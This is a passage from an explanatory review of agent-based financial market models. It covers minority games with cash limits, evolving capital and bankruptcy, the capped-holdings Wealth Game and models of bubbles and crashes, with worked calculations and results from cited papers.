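Weighting the last column by the probabilities gives T = 11/16, or 0.6875. The start of a new epoch makes the same side win twice in a row, after which the alternation resumes. This barely changes the strategies' records, so strategies that recommend alternating still have the best records.

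A master equation is an equation for how the probabilities of a system's possible states change from one step to the next. Here the state is n, the number of agents in the winning group. If agents follow their strategies one at a time, each adaptive decision can have one of three results:

- A member of the losing group joins the winners, with probability T(N − n)/N.
- A member of the winning group leaves, with probability (1 − T)n/N.
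- Nobody moves, because the strategy and the cash rule recommend the same thing.

Let Q(n, j) be the probability that the epoch is still going after j adaptive decisions and that the winning group has n members. Then

Q(n, j+1) = [T(N − n + 1)/N] Q(n − 1, j) + [(1 − T)(n + 1)/N] Q(n + 1, j) + [1 − T(N − n)/N − (1 − T)n/N] Q(n, j)

The first term covers groups that have just gained a member, the second covers groups that have just lost one, and the third covers groups that stayed the same size. The calculation starts at n = 50 and removes any group that reaches 51, since its epoch is over. The probability removed at each step gives the distribution of epoch lifetimes.

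With 101 agents, the first adaptive decision of an epoch adds a member to the winning group with probability 0.35, which ends the epoch. It removes a member with probability 0.15 and otherwise changes nothing. If the group loses a member, it needs two additions before the epoch can end. The group gains about 0.2 members per decision on average, so the net gain of one member that ends an epoch takes about five decisions on average.

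The same probabilities imply that the winning group rarely falls much below 50. When adaptive decisions are very rare, the variance of the number of buyers is about 0.025 per agent, a tenth of what it would be if agents chose at random.

### Smart agents and long epochs

This calculation treats all agents as equally likely to be right, which is reasonable for short epochs but not for long ones. In a population of 101, about 44 agents have a strategy that is right after both histories. *Temporal effects of agent aggregation in the dynamics of a competing population* calls these agents smart. A smart agent in the losing group moves to the winning group the first time it follows its strategy and stays there until the epoch ends. About 6 agents are always wrong and drift to the losing group. The other 51 or so move back and forth between the groups.

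Smart agents therefore collect on the winning side as an epoch goes on. Suppose all 44 are there, along with 6 of the agents that are right half the time. Only those 6 can leave. The losing group then has 45 agents that are right half the time and 6 that are never right. An adaptive decision adds a member to the winning group with probability 0.22 and removes one with probability 0.03, compared with 0.35 and 0.15 when the agents are well mixed.

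The average gain per decision is still about 0.2, which helps explain why the simple equation predicts the mean lifetime correctly. But only half as many agents change sides, and departures from the winning group have almost stopped. An epoch can last very long only if departures repeatedly cancel arrivals, so the chance of such an epoch depends on which agents are in each group, as well as how many.

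Yeung and Wong therefore used a second approximation for long epochs, which tracks how the smart agents gather on the winning side. This let them explain the distribution of lifetimes "to 8 decades of probability", a range in which the most common lifetimes are about a hundred million times as likely as the rarest. This is an unusually precise account of an agent-based model, but they compared the theory with simulations of the same model, so the result is not evidence that winning streaks in real markets have this distribution.

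Two follow-up papers develop the same model. *Stable aggregates in the dynamics of a competing population* (Wong, Ma and Yeung, 2007) again attributes the oscillations to the split into two groups and the epoch lifetimes to the gathering of smart agents. *Epoch lifetimes in the dynamics of a competing population* (Yeung, Ma and Wong, 2007) also takes account of "super agents", which improves the description of short epochs. Both papers suggest applying the model to network routers that have to transmit several classes of traffic fairly.

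### Opposing groups without a cash limit

Agents in a minority game can also split into opposing groups when the game doesn't involve cash. This happens in the Evolutionary Minority Game, which can provide the adaptive part of Yeung and Wong's model. *Self-Organized Segregation within an Evolving Population* (Johnson, Hui and colleagues, 1999) introduced the game. All agents share one table, which records the side that won the last time each history occurred. Each agent has a single number p instead of several strategies, and p is the probability that it bets on the same side winning again. It gains a point for each win and loses one for each defeat. When its score falls below a limit, such as −4, it draws a new p near the old one and starts again from zero.

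In simulations with 101 agents, most ended up with p near 0 or near 1, even though no value of p is best in itself. The number choosing each side varied less than if everyone had tossed a coin, and agents kept their value of p about twice as long.

Johnson and colleagues explain this with a game of three agents. One always follows the table (p = 1), one always does the opposite (p = 0), and one tosses a coin (p = 1/2). The first two are always on opposite sides, so whichever side the third chooses becomes the majority, and it loses every round. Each of the other two wins half the time.

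The result depended on the payoffs. In *Self-Segregation vs. Clustering in the Evolutionary Minority Game*, Hod and Nakar varied the prize for winning relative to the fine for losing. With 10,001 agents and a prize equal to the fine, the population split as before. When the prize was 0.992 of the fine, the agents formed two groups with less extreme values of p, and at 0.971 they crowded around p = 1/2. With a small enough prize, the agents used the two sides less efficiently than if they had chosen by coin toss. The values of p also kept oscillating.

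A 3% cut in the prize was enough to reverse the outcome, which suggests that segregation may not be a general feature of competing populations. The two models also produce segregation in different ways. In the evolutionary game, agents abandon values of p that lose too often, and the size of the prize determines which values survive. In the model with cash, agents alternate even if they learn nothing, and the memory factor and the thresholds determine whether two groups can form. Learning only evens out the groups. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Reinforcement Learning Synergy in Resource Allocation*, found synchronised and opposing clusters among agents that use Q-learning, a method that estimates the long-run value of each action from experience.

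### Cash without profit or loss

Yeung and Wong's model ignores price changes, which is its largest simplification. In the model, an agent that buys at a high price and sells at a low one ends up with the same cash as an agent that does the opposite.

The model leaves out the effect of price changes on agents' cash. Suppose groups of 51 and 50 agents trade in opposite directions, and each surplus order moves the price by 1%. The price rises from 100 to 101 when the larger group buys and falls back to 100 when it sells in the next round. If trades go through at the new price, the larger group keeps buying at 101 and selling at 100, while the smaller group buys at 100 and sells at 101. Over an epoch of 50 rounds, a member of the larger group that reinvested what remained of its stake each time would lose about 22% of it. In the model, both groups' cash keeps alternating between 0.71 and 0.29.

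The minority payoff is reasonable here because positions last one round and the price keeps reversing. But the model records the minority's profit only as points for strategies. Winning or losing doesn't change how much an agent can trade, so a long epoch doesn't change how strongly each group can move the price.

In *From market games to real-world markets*, Jefferies, Hart and colleagues (2000) gave each agent a cash account and a share account and let it trade at a moving price. A buyer spends a fraction of its cash and a seller sells a fraction of its shares. The fraction is larger when the agent has more confidence in its strategy. If the price is constant and every agent always trades the fraction 1 − a, these rules reduce to Yeung and Wong's cash update. When the price moves, similar rules produce gains and losses. Agents that become rich place larger orders and affect the price more,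 while the small orders of poor agents form background noise.

The agents of Jefferies and colleagues can also wait, and they trade only when their best strategy has a good enough record. Yeung and Wong's agents have to trade in every round, and the two-round cycle depends on this. A real trader who is short of cash can't buy, but doesn't have to sell in the next round, and many would hold on to what they had. The cycle also requires all agents to trade at the same intervals. Differences in the memory factor don't disrupt it, because it takes two rounds for any value of a below 2/3. But if agents traded at different intervals, those who started together would soon be trading at different times, and one group's purchases would no longer reliably meet the other's sales.

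Yeung's later work, *The application of statistical mechanics on the study of glassy behaviors* (2009), reintroduces prices. Its market models vary both the sensitivity of the price to orders and the strength of market impact, and their agents create price trends and then follow them.

Bankruptcy can be rare even when a model tracks each agent's capital. Jefferies and colleagues allowed agents to go bankrupt, but this happened so seldom that they didn't add a rule for replacing them. Their agents usually trade only part of what they have, so a long losing streak shrinks an account without emptying it.

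## What happens when losing agents run out of money?

In Yeung and Wong's model, agents can run short of cash but never become richer or poorer. In *From Minority Games to real markets*, Challet, Chessa, Marsili and Zhang instead let wealth grow with success and shrink with failure. Each speculator's orders are proportional to its wealth, so a strategy that keeps losing gradually stops affecting the market.

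Speculators who trade only with each other tend to lose everything in this game. If producers also trade, some speculators survive, and their capital grows until their orders have removed the patterns they were exploiting. Whether any patterns remain depends on the number of speculators for each possible piece of public information.

### Trading a fixed fraction of capital

A speculator with capital c trades the same invested fraction ε of it in every round, and buys or sells as its best strategy recommends. A producer always trades the same amount. The excess demand A is now the value of all purchases minus the value of all sales, and the volume V is the two added together. The logarithm of the price changes by A/V, which is the return. (The original paper gives the return the opposite sign, but the payoffs are the same.) The speculator's capital changes by the minority payoff:

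c(t+1) = c(t) × [1 − ε s A/V]

where s is +1 for buying and −1 for selling. With ε = 0.1 and a return of 0.2, every speculator that bought loses 2% of its capital and every one that sold gains 2%. Since A can't exceed V, no speculator loses more than the fraction ε in a round. Its capital can shrink towards zero without ever getting there, so bankruptcy in this model means having too little capital to matter.

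The following example has only one piece of public information, after which the producers together always buy 20 units. Two speculators start with a capital of 10 each. One always sells and the other always buys. Each trades half its capital every round, far more than in the simulations, to keep the table short.

| Round | Seller's capital | Buyer's capital | A | V | Return A/V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
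| 1 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 13.3 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 30.0 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 17.0 | 4.8 | 13.9 | 30.9 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 20.9 | 3.7 | 11.4 | 32.3 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 24.6 | 3.1 | 9.3 | 33.8 | 0.27 |
| 6 | 27.9 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 35.3 | 0.21 |
| Eventually | 41.7 | 1.7 | 0 | 41.7 | 0 |

The seller's capital grows by a third in round 1 but by only 10% in round 6, because by then its own sales absorb most of the surplus demand. Growth stops once its order matches everyone else's purchases. With more capital, it would be on the majority side and would lose money until it fell back to that level. A strategy therefore becomes less profitable as more money is invested in it.

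The buyer has the worst possible strategy but keeps 1.7, because its losses end when the price stops moving. A buyer that started with more would also end with more.

The seller can grow rich by selling in a rising market only because the model rewards agents for being in the minority. With many pieces of public information, producers buy after some and sell after others, so the price has no upward trend.

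### Why speculators need producers

The agents' payoffs in a round sum to −A²/V. Without producers, the speculators bear this whole loss, which is a fraction ε(A/V)² of their combined capital. For 100 equally rich speculators who choose at random, (A/V)² averages 1/100. With ε = 0.1, they lose about 0.1% of their capital per round and half of it in about 700 rounds. Their orders shrink along with their capital, so A/V doesn't fall, and the losses continue at the same percentage rate unless purchases and sales balance exactly.

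When the market includes producers, whose orders don't shrink, speculators can recover from their losses. As speculators become poorer, they affect the price less, so the patterns created by the producers' orders reappear and good strategies become profitable again. According to *From Minority Games to real markets*, the speculators' capital adjusts until their average gain is zero. The surviving speculators keep some wealth, and the producers bear all the remaining losses.

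Producers can keep paying because the model gives them unlimited outside income. Galla, Mosetti and Zhang, in *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets*, give the example of international companies that must trade currencies but make their profits in other businesses. An earlier model, in *Capital flow in a two-component dynamical system*, includes outside income explicitly by adding to the producers' wealth every 120 rounds.

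Without producers, speculators in the minority game are ruined because the payoff rule gives winners less than losers lose. This doesn't happen in every trading model. In one from Felix Patzelt's dissertation, *Instability and Information*, agents exchange money for shares at a common price. Every payment by a buyer goes to a seller, so the total amounts of money and shares never change. Individual speculators can still lose nearly everything, but the group can't, even without producers.

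### Trading less after losses

In the cash-and-share market of Jefferies and colleagues, the invested fraction isn't constant. It equals the agent's confidence in its best strategy:

(score of the best strategy − threshold) / T

where T is the number of past rounds that count towards the score. Suppose T is 50 and the best strategy has a score of 10. An agent with a threshold of zero invests 20% of its cash when it buys, or sells 20% of its shares. If its own recent trades have gone badly, it raises the threshold. At a threshold of 8 it trades only 4%, and at 10 it stops trading.

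Agents therefore cut back after losses, which helps explain why bankruptcies were so rare in this model. Speculators who always invest the same fraction don't have this protection.

Jefferies and colleagues didn't need producers either, but their agents soon learned to make money from the market-maker by buying together, waiting and then selling. To stop this, the modellers let the market-maker widen the gap between its buying and selling prices whenever it was losing money, which kept its average wealth close to zero.

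### Fifty speculators and fifty producers

*From Minority Games to real markets* first considers agents with unequal but fixed capital. The usual transition between a predictable and an unpredictable market still occurs, but its position depends on how unequal the agents are. The analysis breaks down if wealth follows a power law with infinite variance. The richest agent then dominates the sums that describe the market, and these sums no longer settle to a typical value as the number of agents grows.

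Wealth was less concentrated when capital evolved. The main simulations had 50 speculators and 50 producers and usually took about a million rounds to settle. Among the speculators, the frequency of large fortunes fell exponentially with their size, and some ended up with almost nothing.

The market became less predictable as the number of information states P fell, and predictability vanished at an information ratio α of about 0.6. The paper's appendix defines α as P divided by the number of speculators alone. With that definition, the critical point is at about 30 information states, or 0.3 states per agent when producers are also counted. Speculators were richest at the critical point, and extreme returns were far more common near it than in a bell curve. The paper reports that below the critical point, the return was zero after every piece of public information. The price stopped moving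 and capital stopped changing hands, as in the last row of the table above.

These results hardly changed when the producers' wealth followed a power law instead of an exponential distribution. The paper reports that the results depended "very weakly" on ε as long as ε was small.

In a second version, a newcomer with random strategies and a capital of 1 replaced any speculator whose capital fell below a small threshold. Speculators could also sit out a round if their strategies were doing badly. With 100 speculators, 10 producers and ε = 0.1, the critical point was at about 0.32. This was roughly half the earlier value, but the two versions differed in several ways, so it is impossible to say which difference caused the shift.

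Replacement also brings new money into the game, because every newcomer starts with more capital than the agent it replaces had left. Challet's model of traders who open and close positions has no newcomers.

### One strategy per agent

These models are hard to solve mathematically when speculators have several strategies. Galla, Mosetti and Zhang explain that agents switch strategies quickly while their capital changes slowly, and a theory has to separate the two processes. *Minority games, evolving capitals and replicator dynamics* (Galla and Zhang, 2009) avoids the problem by giving each agent a single random strategy, so speculators make no decisions and only the amount of money behind each strategy changes.

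In the predictable phase, exactly half of the speculators go bankrupt if the population is very large. Strategies are random, and each is as likely as its mirror image, which buys whenever the original sells. A strategy with so little capital that it had no effect on the price would therefore be equally likely to make a profit or a loss. Strategies that would make a loss under those conditions see their capital shrink to nothing, while the capital of the others grows until their own market impact has removed the profit. The survivors' final capital is proportional to the advantage they would have had with no market impact, so it follows one half of a bell curve.

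Let p be the share of producers among all N agents. (The paper's text also defines p as the share of speculators, but its formulas only work for producers.) Galla and Zhang found that predictability vanishes at

critical α = (1 − p)/2

with α = P/N. Above this value, if each producer trades one unit, their formula for predictability simplifies to

H/N = p × (1 − critical α / α)

Without speculators, H/N would be p, so the bracket is the part of the producers' pattern that speculators do not remove. Their theory also gives the average capital of speculators. The table shows the results for p = 0.5 and lists the numbers of information states for a market of 100 agents. The formulas are exact only for very large populations.

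| α | Information states | H/N | Part of the pattern left | Speculator's average order (producer = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0.375 | 75% | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.083 | 17% | 1.26 |
| 0.25 | 25 | 0 | 0% | infinite |

The averages include the bankrupt half of the agents, so the average order among survivors is twice as large. In a finite market, the infinite value becomes a rounded peak, much like the peak in wealth in the simulations with two strategies per agent.

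### Counting conditions and survivors

The critical value also follows from a simple count. For H to be zero, the speculators' orders have to cancel the producers' orders on average after every possible piece of public information. With one strategy per agent, this gives one equation for each of the P information states:

sum of the speculators' signed orders = −(sum of the producers' signed orders)

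The producers' orders are fixed and half the speculators are bankrupt, so the only unknowns are the surviving speculators' capitals. In a market of 100 agents with p = 0.5, 50 are speculators, of whom 25 survive. With 30 information states, their capitals would have to satisfy 30 equations in 25 unknowns, which is generally impossible. With 25 states, there are as many equations as unknowns. For N agents, there are (1 − p)N/2 survivors and αN equations, and these numbers are equal at α = (1 − p)/2.

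With 20 states, there are more unknowns than equations, so many distributions of capital satisfy all the equations. Each speculator's starting capital determines which one the market reaches. The infinite wealth at the critical point also makes sense in these terms, because solving a large random system with only just enough unknowns usually takes very large values.

This argument assumes that half of the speculators survive. Landmann and Engel (2019) give independent support in *On non-negative solutions to large systems of random linear equations*. They asked when a large random system of equations has a solution without negative numbers, which is the requirement here because capital can't be negative. If the coefficients average zero, as they do when strategies prescribe buying and selling equally often, the system needs two unknowns for every equation, or two speculators for every information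 state in this market. Their numerical tests gave a threshold of 2.001 ± 0.002.

The proof begins with Farkas' lemma, which leaves two possibilities for the market. Either some set of capitals cancels the producers' orders, or the information states can be given positive or negative weights such that no speculator is, on balance, opposed to the producers. Under any given weighting, a random strategy is as likely to be opposed as not, so each additional speculator rules out some of the weightings. In a large market, none remain once there are two speculators per state.

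The transition is less sharp in small markets. For random strategies, the chance that some set of capitals cancels the producers' orders equals the chance of getting at least P heads when tossing one coin per speculator, where P is the number of information states. With 50 speculators, this chance is about 94% for 20 information states, 56% for 25 and 10% for 30. *Systems of random linear equations and the phase transition in MacArthur's resource-competition model* (2018) likewise compares simulated systems with 25, 125 and 525 equations and finds a steeper transition in the larger ones.

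In the averaged form of the game that Galla and Zhang solved, the market always reaches a solution if one exists. Each speculator's capital moves in the direction that reduces H, and H is a bowl-shaped function of all the capitals, so the process can't get stuck in a false minimum. As long as every speculator starts with some money, H falls to the lowest value that non-negative capitals allow.

The same mathematics applies to competition between species. In a model by the ecologist Robert MacArthur, species live on resources that arrive at fixed rates. Species correspond to speculators, resources to information states, and the supply of resources to the producers' orders. Landmann and Engel describe a "vulnerable" phase, in which the species can't make full use of every resource, and a "shielded" phase, in which they can. The shielded phase corresponds to the unpredictable market. The exact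 threshold of two speculators per state doesn't apply to species, because they only consume resources, whereas speculators can buy or sell.

### Capital as a population

Evolutionary game theory describes this kind of selection with the replicator equation. If x is the share of a population that uses a certain strategy, then

rate of change of x = x × (payoff of the strategy − average payoff)

Capital in the minority game also grows in proportion to its size and to the payoff of its strategy, but total capital can rise or fall. If x is instead a strategy's share of all the speculators' capital, its growth rate depends on the strategy's return minus the speculators' average return, and for small ε it follows the replicator equation. If a strategy loses 1% while speculators as a group lose 3%, its share grows by about 2%.

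Galla and Zhang studied the majority game, where total capital grows without limit. Strategies that agree with the crowd make money and place larger orders, which strengthens the crowd and raises the reward for joining it. In simulations with 100 agents, some agents' capital exploded while others' appeared to go to zero. A constant drain on every agent's capital didn't stabilize the market. Total capital still exploded under a weak drain and vanished under one three times as strong. Setting the drain equal to the average payoff keeps total capital constant and turns the game into replicator dynamics.

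They then added a penalty that grows with a strategy's share. A large enough penalty led the population to the same final state whatever the starting shares, while a smaller one allowed many final states. At the boundary between these cases, half of the strategies survived, as in the minority game. But H stayed above zero at every setting Galla and Zhang tried, meaning that some patterns remained. Bankruptcy alone therefore doesn't make a market unpredictable. In the minority game, the survivors' growth weakens the patterns they profited from, while in the majority game it strengthens them.

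### Averages and single rounds

Galla and Zhang's solution applies to an averaged game, in which capital responds to all P information states at once. This game settles down completely, and ε affects only how long that takes. In the actual game, one state comes up at random in each round, so the capitals keep fluctuating, and a larger ε makes the fluctuations larger.

The movements also reduce capital over time. A speculator that gains 10% and then loses 10% has 99% of its capital left, although its average return is zero. If gains and losses of equal size are equally common, capital shrinks by a fraction of about ε²(A/V)²/2 per round. For a typical return of 0.1, a speculator that invests 1% of its capital loses half of it in about 1.4 million rounds, and one that invests 10% does so in about 14,000. To survive, a speculator needs a positive average gain, and the more it invests, the larger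 that gain must be. *From Minority Games to real markets* accounts for this by requiring the average change in the logarithm of capital to be zero, but the calculation it proposes covers only small ε.

The averaged theory works well at small ε. Galla and Zhang simulated the actual game for a million rounds with ε = 0.01, and their formulas matched both the predictability and the average wealth above the critical point. As the theory predicts, it made no difference whether all producers had the same capital or their capitals followed an exponential distribution.

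### Does the invested fraction matter?

Patzelt disputes the claim that ε has little effect. He simulated markets with 512 information states, 16 producers and a varying number of speculators with two strategies each, setting ε to 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1. He discarded the first ten million rounds of every run so that the initial adjustment wouldn't distort the results.

In markets with many speculators, returns varied less when ε was larger, although one might expect larger orders to cause larger price swings. Patzelt explains this by treating the redistribution of capital as a form of learning by the whole market. Money moves towards strategies that offset the current patterns, and ε determines how fast. When a speculator switches to its other strategy, orders that used to cancel no longer do, and the capitals have to adjust again. A larger ε shortens this adjustment.

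The explanation fits his results for speculators with one strategy, who never switch. With ε = 0.01 and more than two speculators per information state, the variance of returns fell to about 10⁻³⁰, effectively zero. This agrees with Galla and Zhang's critical point. With two strategies, returns always fluctuated somewhat, even when there were more than enough speculators to cancel every pattern.

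That contradicts the original report that the market with two strategies per speculator comes to a complete stop. Patzelt notes that the original report showed the variance only on a linear scale, where a very small value looks like zero. The two studies also simulated different markets, one with as many producers as speculators and the other with very few producers. The original claim may well hold for average wealth and for the large fluctuations above the critical point, but Patzelt's results show that it fails for the small fluctuations that remain below that point.

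At all three values of ε, Patzelt's markets lacked the steep rise in volatility seen in the crowded phase of the ordinary game. When capital evolves, agents who keep crowding onto the losing side lose money, and their orders shrink.

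## How do limits on holdings create price cycles?

When an agent's orders depend on its wealth, losing agents gradually drop out of the market. A cap on holdings abruptly stops even winning agents from buying more. Suppose a group of agents has learned to buy whenever the price is rising. Their purchases keep the price rising until they reach the cap, after which they can only hold or sell. *Models of Financial Markets with Extensive Participation Incentives* (Yeung, Wong and Zhang, 2007) introduces the Wealth Game, a market model built around such a cap. Under some settings, its price rises and falls in regular cycles without any outside news.

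### The rules of the Wealth Game

In each round, an agent buys one unit of a stock, sells one unit or does nothing. Its holdings must stay between −K and K units. Negative holdings mean the agent has sold borrowed stock, which pays off if the price falls. The cap is the same for everyone, so an agent with heavy losses still trades as much as a rich one.

Excess demand moves the price itself, not its logarithm:

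P(t+1) = P(t) + sign(A) × |A|^γ

The exponent γ, between 0 and 1, is the price sensitivity. If buyers outnumber sellers by 100, the price rises by 1 when γ is 0, by 10 when γ is 0.5 and by 100 when γ is 1. At low γ, the size of the surplus hardly matters. All trades in a round go through at the same price, somewhere between the old price and the new one:

trade price = (1 − β) × P(t) + β × P(t+1)

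At β = 0 everyone trades at the old price, and at β = 1 everyone trades at the new one.

A strategy table assigns an action to each pattern of recent price moves, and that action can be to buy, sell or hold. An agent uses whichever of its strategies would have earned the most since the start of the game under the same limit on holdings. A strategy that bought long ago and still holds therefore keeps gaining while the price rises. In the minority game and the $-game, holding adds nothing to a strategy's score.

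### Buying and selling on alternate rounds

Suppose the price is 100, γ is 0.5 and buyers outnumber sellers by 100. The price rises to 110. In the next round the same agents sell, and it falls back to 100. With β = 0.4, they buy at 104 and sell at 106, a gain of 2 each. With β = 0.6, they buy at 106 and sell at 104, a loss of 2. In general,

gain per cycle = (1 − 2β) × |A|^γ

Below β = 0.5, the profit improves the scores of the strategies that produce the cycle, so agents keep using them. Agents who trade in the opposite order lose the same amount and remain a minority. Agents whose strategies buy more often than they sell soon reach the cap and drop out. At β = 0.5 the profit is zero, and above it the agents who trade against the crowd gain instead. Agents then leave the crowd, and the cycle breaks up. In simulations with γ = 0.5 and K = 1, predictability vanished and volatility fell sharply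 once β passed 0.5.

Yeung and Wong's model with cash also has a two-round cycle, but its two groups are nearly equal in size and their orders almost cancel. In the Wealth Game one group dominates, so A grows in proportion to the number of agents. Yeung and colleagues call the profitable agents arbitrageurs and compare them to privileged traders whose orders go through before the price has moved much. The comparison is loose because every agent in the model trades at the same price.

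### The four stages of a trend

Longer cycles appear when γ is low, and they can survive at values of β well above 0.5. They depend on "trendsetters", whose strategy is to buy after a run of rises and sell after a run of falls. With K = 3, a cycle goes as follows:

1. The trendsetters buy. They start at −3 units and take six rounds to reach +3. Each round of purchases raises the price, which gives them another signal to buy.
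2. A group of "fickle" agents, who switch between two strategies, carries the price further. They were selling during the first stage, but their buying strategies now have the better scores. When they reach the cap as well, the price stops moving.
3. An unchanged price gives the agents no signal, so the model draws one at random. When it draws a fall, the trendsetters start selling and go from +3 to −3 in six rounds.
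4. The falling price has improved the scores of the fickle agents' selling strategies, so they sell until they reach −3. The market is then quiet until a random signal starts the next rise.

Trendsetters lose money when the price reverses because they can change their holdings by only one unit per round. The table shows a trendsetter that holds three units when the price peaks at 100. The price then falls by 1 each round, and β is 0.5.

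| Round after the peak | Price | Units held | Gain or loss since the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | +3 | 0 |
| 1 | 99 | +2 | −2.5 |
| 2 | 98 | +1 | −4 |
| 3 | 97 | 0 | −4.5 |
| 4 | 96 | −1 | −4 |
| 5 | 95 | −2 | −2.5 |
| 6 | 94 | −3 | 0 |
| 7 | 93 | −3 | +3 |
| 8 | 92 | −3 | +6 |

The trendsetter needs 2K rounds to break even, and it profits only if the price keeps falling after the trendsetter has reached its holdings cap. An agent that starts selling a round late is still down 5.5 after round 6 and doesn't break even until round 8. By then the trendsetters have stopped trading, so the fickle agents have to keep the price moving.

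This is why the cycle occurs only at low γ. There are fewer fickle agents than trendsetters, and at high γ a smaller group moves the price much less. If the fickle group is a quarter of the size, each of its rounds moves the price 76% as far as a trendsetters' round at γ = 0.2, but only 33% as far at γ = 0.8. At high γ, the slower trendsetters therefore can't recover their losses, and the cycle stops.

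The fickle agents lose money in every cycle, but the cycle survived when Yeung and colleagues let agents stay out and earn interest instead. Both of a fickle agent's strategies make money on average over a whole cycle, so both look better than staying out. The agent loses because it switches between them at the wrong times, which the strategies' scores don't measure.

Agents also lost money by reversing their positions slowly when the game used real market prices. Baek, Lee and Jeong (2010), in *Market behavior and performance of different strategy evaluation schemes*, ran the game on Korean share prices, as Yeung and colleagues had done with Hong Kong's Hang Seng Index. Their agents profited from negative holdings during the 1997 crash but lost heavily in the 1998 recovery because they could buy back only one unit at a time.

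### The irregular phase

When γ is high and β is above 0.5, neither kind of cycle lasts. Trends start to form and then break off, with abrupt changes in between, and larger fluctuations contain smaller ones. Yeung and colleagues consider this phase the most like a real market. Very large price changes are more common than in a bell curve, although their frequency depends heavily on the settings.

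The price can wander over the long run only if γ is below 1. At γ = 1, each surplus order moves the price by one unit, so the total change in price equals the total change in agents' holdings. If 1,000 agents start with no stock and each agent's holdings are capped at 3 units, the price can never be more than 3,000 units from where it started. Challet's model of traders who open and close positions has a cap of one unit and a similar bound on the logarithm of the price. In some of his simulations, the price reached this bound during a bubble and got stuck there.

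At lower γ, the price also depends on how orders are bunched. Suppose γ is 0.5 and 100 agents buy in the same round, which raises the price by 10. If they later sell in four groups of 25, each group lowers the price by 5. The price ends up 10 below where it began, although everyone's holdings are the same as at the start.

### Who pays whom?

With K = 3, agents make money on average over most of the range of γ and β, which seems to answer the objection that speculators have no reason to play. But their profits come entirely from the market-maker who fills their surplus orders. In the two-round example with β = 0.4, the market-maker sells 100 units at 104 and buys them back at 106, losing 200 per cycle.

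Andersen and Sornette found that when agents in the $-game were limited to one position each, the winner depended on how many past rounds the agents remembered. Agents who remembered one round always beat the market-maker, while those who remembered eleven always lost. The market-maker adjusted the price to keep its stock of assets small, but Yeung and colleagues report that this method earned no profit in the Wealth Game.

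They instead let the market-maker charge a bid-ask spread, which means selling at a slightly higher price than it pays when buying. They tried three rules in a market of 100 agents:

- **A fixed spread.** Only one value balanced the two sides in the long run, and the market had no way of knowing it in advance.
- **A fixed percentage of the price.** The price tended to move further from zero over time, so the charge grew. At 0.3%, the market-maker was making a profit by the end of the simulation.
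- **An adjustable percentage.** The market-maker raised the charge when its wealth was below a target and lowered it when its wealth was above. With a target of zero, the wealth of both sides settled down.

The adjustable rule resembles the one that Jefferies and colleagues used earlier. A target of zero represents strong competition between market-makers, which is a reasonable assumption for some real markets. *Relation between Bid-Ask Spread, Impact and Volatility in Order-Driven Markets* (Wyart, Bouchaud and colleagues, 2008) found that spreads on electronic markets were proportional to the price impact of trades, as they should be if market-making is barely profitable. Spreads were significantly larger on the New York Stock Exchange, where specialist dealers appeared to earn monopoly profits.

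Even with a spread, agents and market-makers can gain only at each other's expense. Yeung and colleagues therefore opened the market to newcomers. At regular intervals, an agent with zero wealth and new random strategies replaces the poorest agent. If the departing agent has lost 50, the total wealth in the market rises by 50. Agents and market-makers can now both gain on average, but only because the average excludes the losses of agents who left.

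Newcomers do badly when turnover is fast. Yeung and colleagues compared each agent's chance of lasting until round 10,000 with its chance if departures were random. When one of the 100 agents left every ten rounds, the latest arrivals did much worse than under random departures, while early entrants did better. A newcomer starts with no wealth among agents who have already built up gains, and it has only ten rounds before the next departure. When one agent left every 1,000 rounds, most newcomers did better than under random departures, though only ten agents left during the whole simulation. Newcomers who started with average wealth had no disadvantage even when turnover was fast, so the main problem seems to be starting with none.

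### When cash ends the boom

Price cycles can arise without a fixed cap on holdings. In *Bubbles, crashes and intermittency in agent based market models*, Giardina and Bouchaud studied agents who can't borrow money or sell stock they don't own. A buyer spends a fraction ε of its cash, typically about 1%, and a seller sells the same fraction of its stock. Agents can also stay out of the market and earn interest.

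A bubble starts when a few price rises reward the strategies that recommend buying. Agents who have such a strategy keep buying, and most of the others become inactive. But once the price has doubled, the same cash buys half as many shares, so the price rises half as fast. Interest is the only source of new cash, so the price's growth rate falls towards the interest rate, and buying then earns little more than staying out of the market.

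Limited cash flattens the bubble but doesn't end it. In the simulations, bubbles never ended without fundamentalists. Any agent may act as a fundamentalist by ignoring its strategies and selling, and this becomes more likely when the long-run return is far above the normal growth rate. Eventually enough agents sell at once that the price falls. About half of the active agents have strategies that call for selling after this first fall. They hold a lot of stock, while the remaining buyers have little cash, so the price crashes. In the Wealth Game, the random signal after a standstill ends the bubble instead.

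These cycles appear when ε/λ is below about 0.4, where λ is the liquidity and the order imbalance is measured as a fraction of all shares. Orders then have a weak effect on the price, as they do at low γ in the Wealth Game. But the cycles tend to die out over very long periods, because agents who buy during bubbles do poorly and eventually can't afford to sustain another one. To study the cycles for longer, Giardina and Bouchaud had to give each agent a strategy and its mirror image. The Wealth Game doesn't have this problem because its fixed cap lets losers keep trading at full size.

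*Price Trends in a Simplified Model of the Wealth Game* (Cheung and Wong, 2010) combines a cap with a cash limit. The model has no market-maker, so agents on the larger side can trade only part of what they want, but unfilled orders still move the price. Yeung and colleagues had found that without a market-maker the price rises or falls forever, because agents repeat their unfilled orders. Cheung and Wong prevented this by making agents stop buying when the price exceeds their cash, with a similar rule for sellers. The cash of the richest agents then sets the peak price. Agents hardly trade once the cycle is established.

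In this version, cash limits end each trend, but the cap still determines whether the cycle can continue. A trend-follower needs about 2K rounds to recover from each of the cycle's two reversals, and the market pauses for an average of two rounds at the top and two at the bottom. These add up to about 4K + 4 rounds. Cheung and Wong put the shortest sustainable cycle at about 4K + 5 rounds, or 17 for K = 3.

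At higher γ, each round moves the price further, so the price reaches the cash limit sooner and the cycle gets shorter. With 1,000 agents and starting cash of 100, the formula for one common type of cycle gives 181 rounds at γ = 0.2, 27 at γ = 0.5 and 14 at γ = 0.6. The 14-round cycle is too short to survive, because γ is above the critical value for this type, 0.57. The critical value is about 0.65 for the two other types analysed. These values match the simulations well, and they are higher if agents start with more cash.

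Cheung and Wong compared how much stock each group could buy or sell before reaching the cap, and calculated that the cycle also requires at least about 18% of the strategies given to agents to be trend-following. These thresholds apply to a market that starts without a trend. When they gradually raised γ in a market that was already cycling, the cycle continued past the threshold for γ.

### Are real prices like this?

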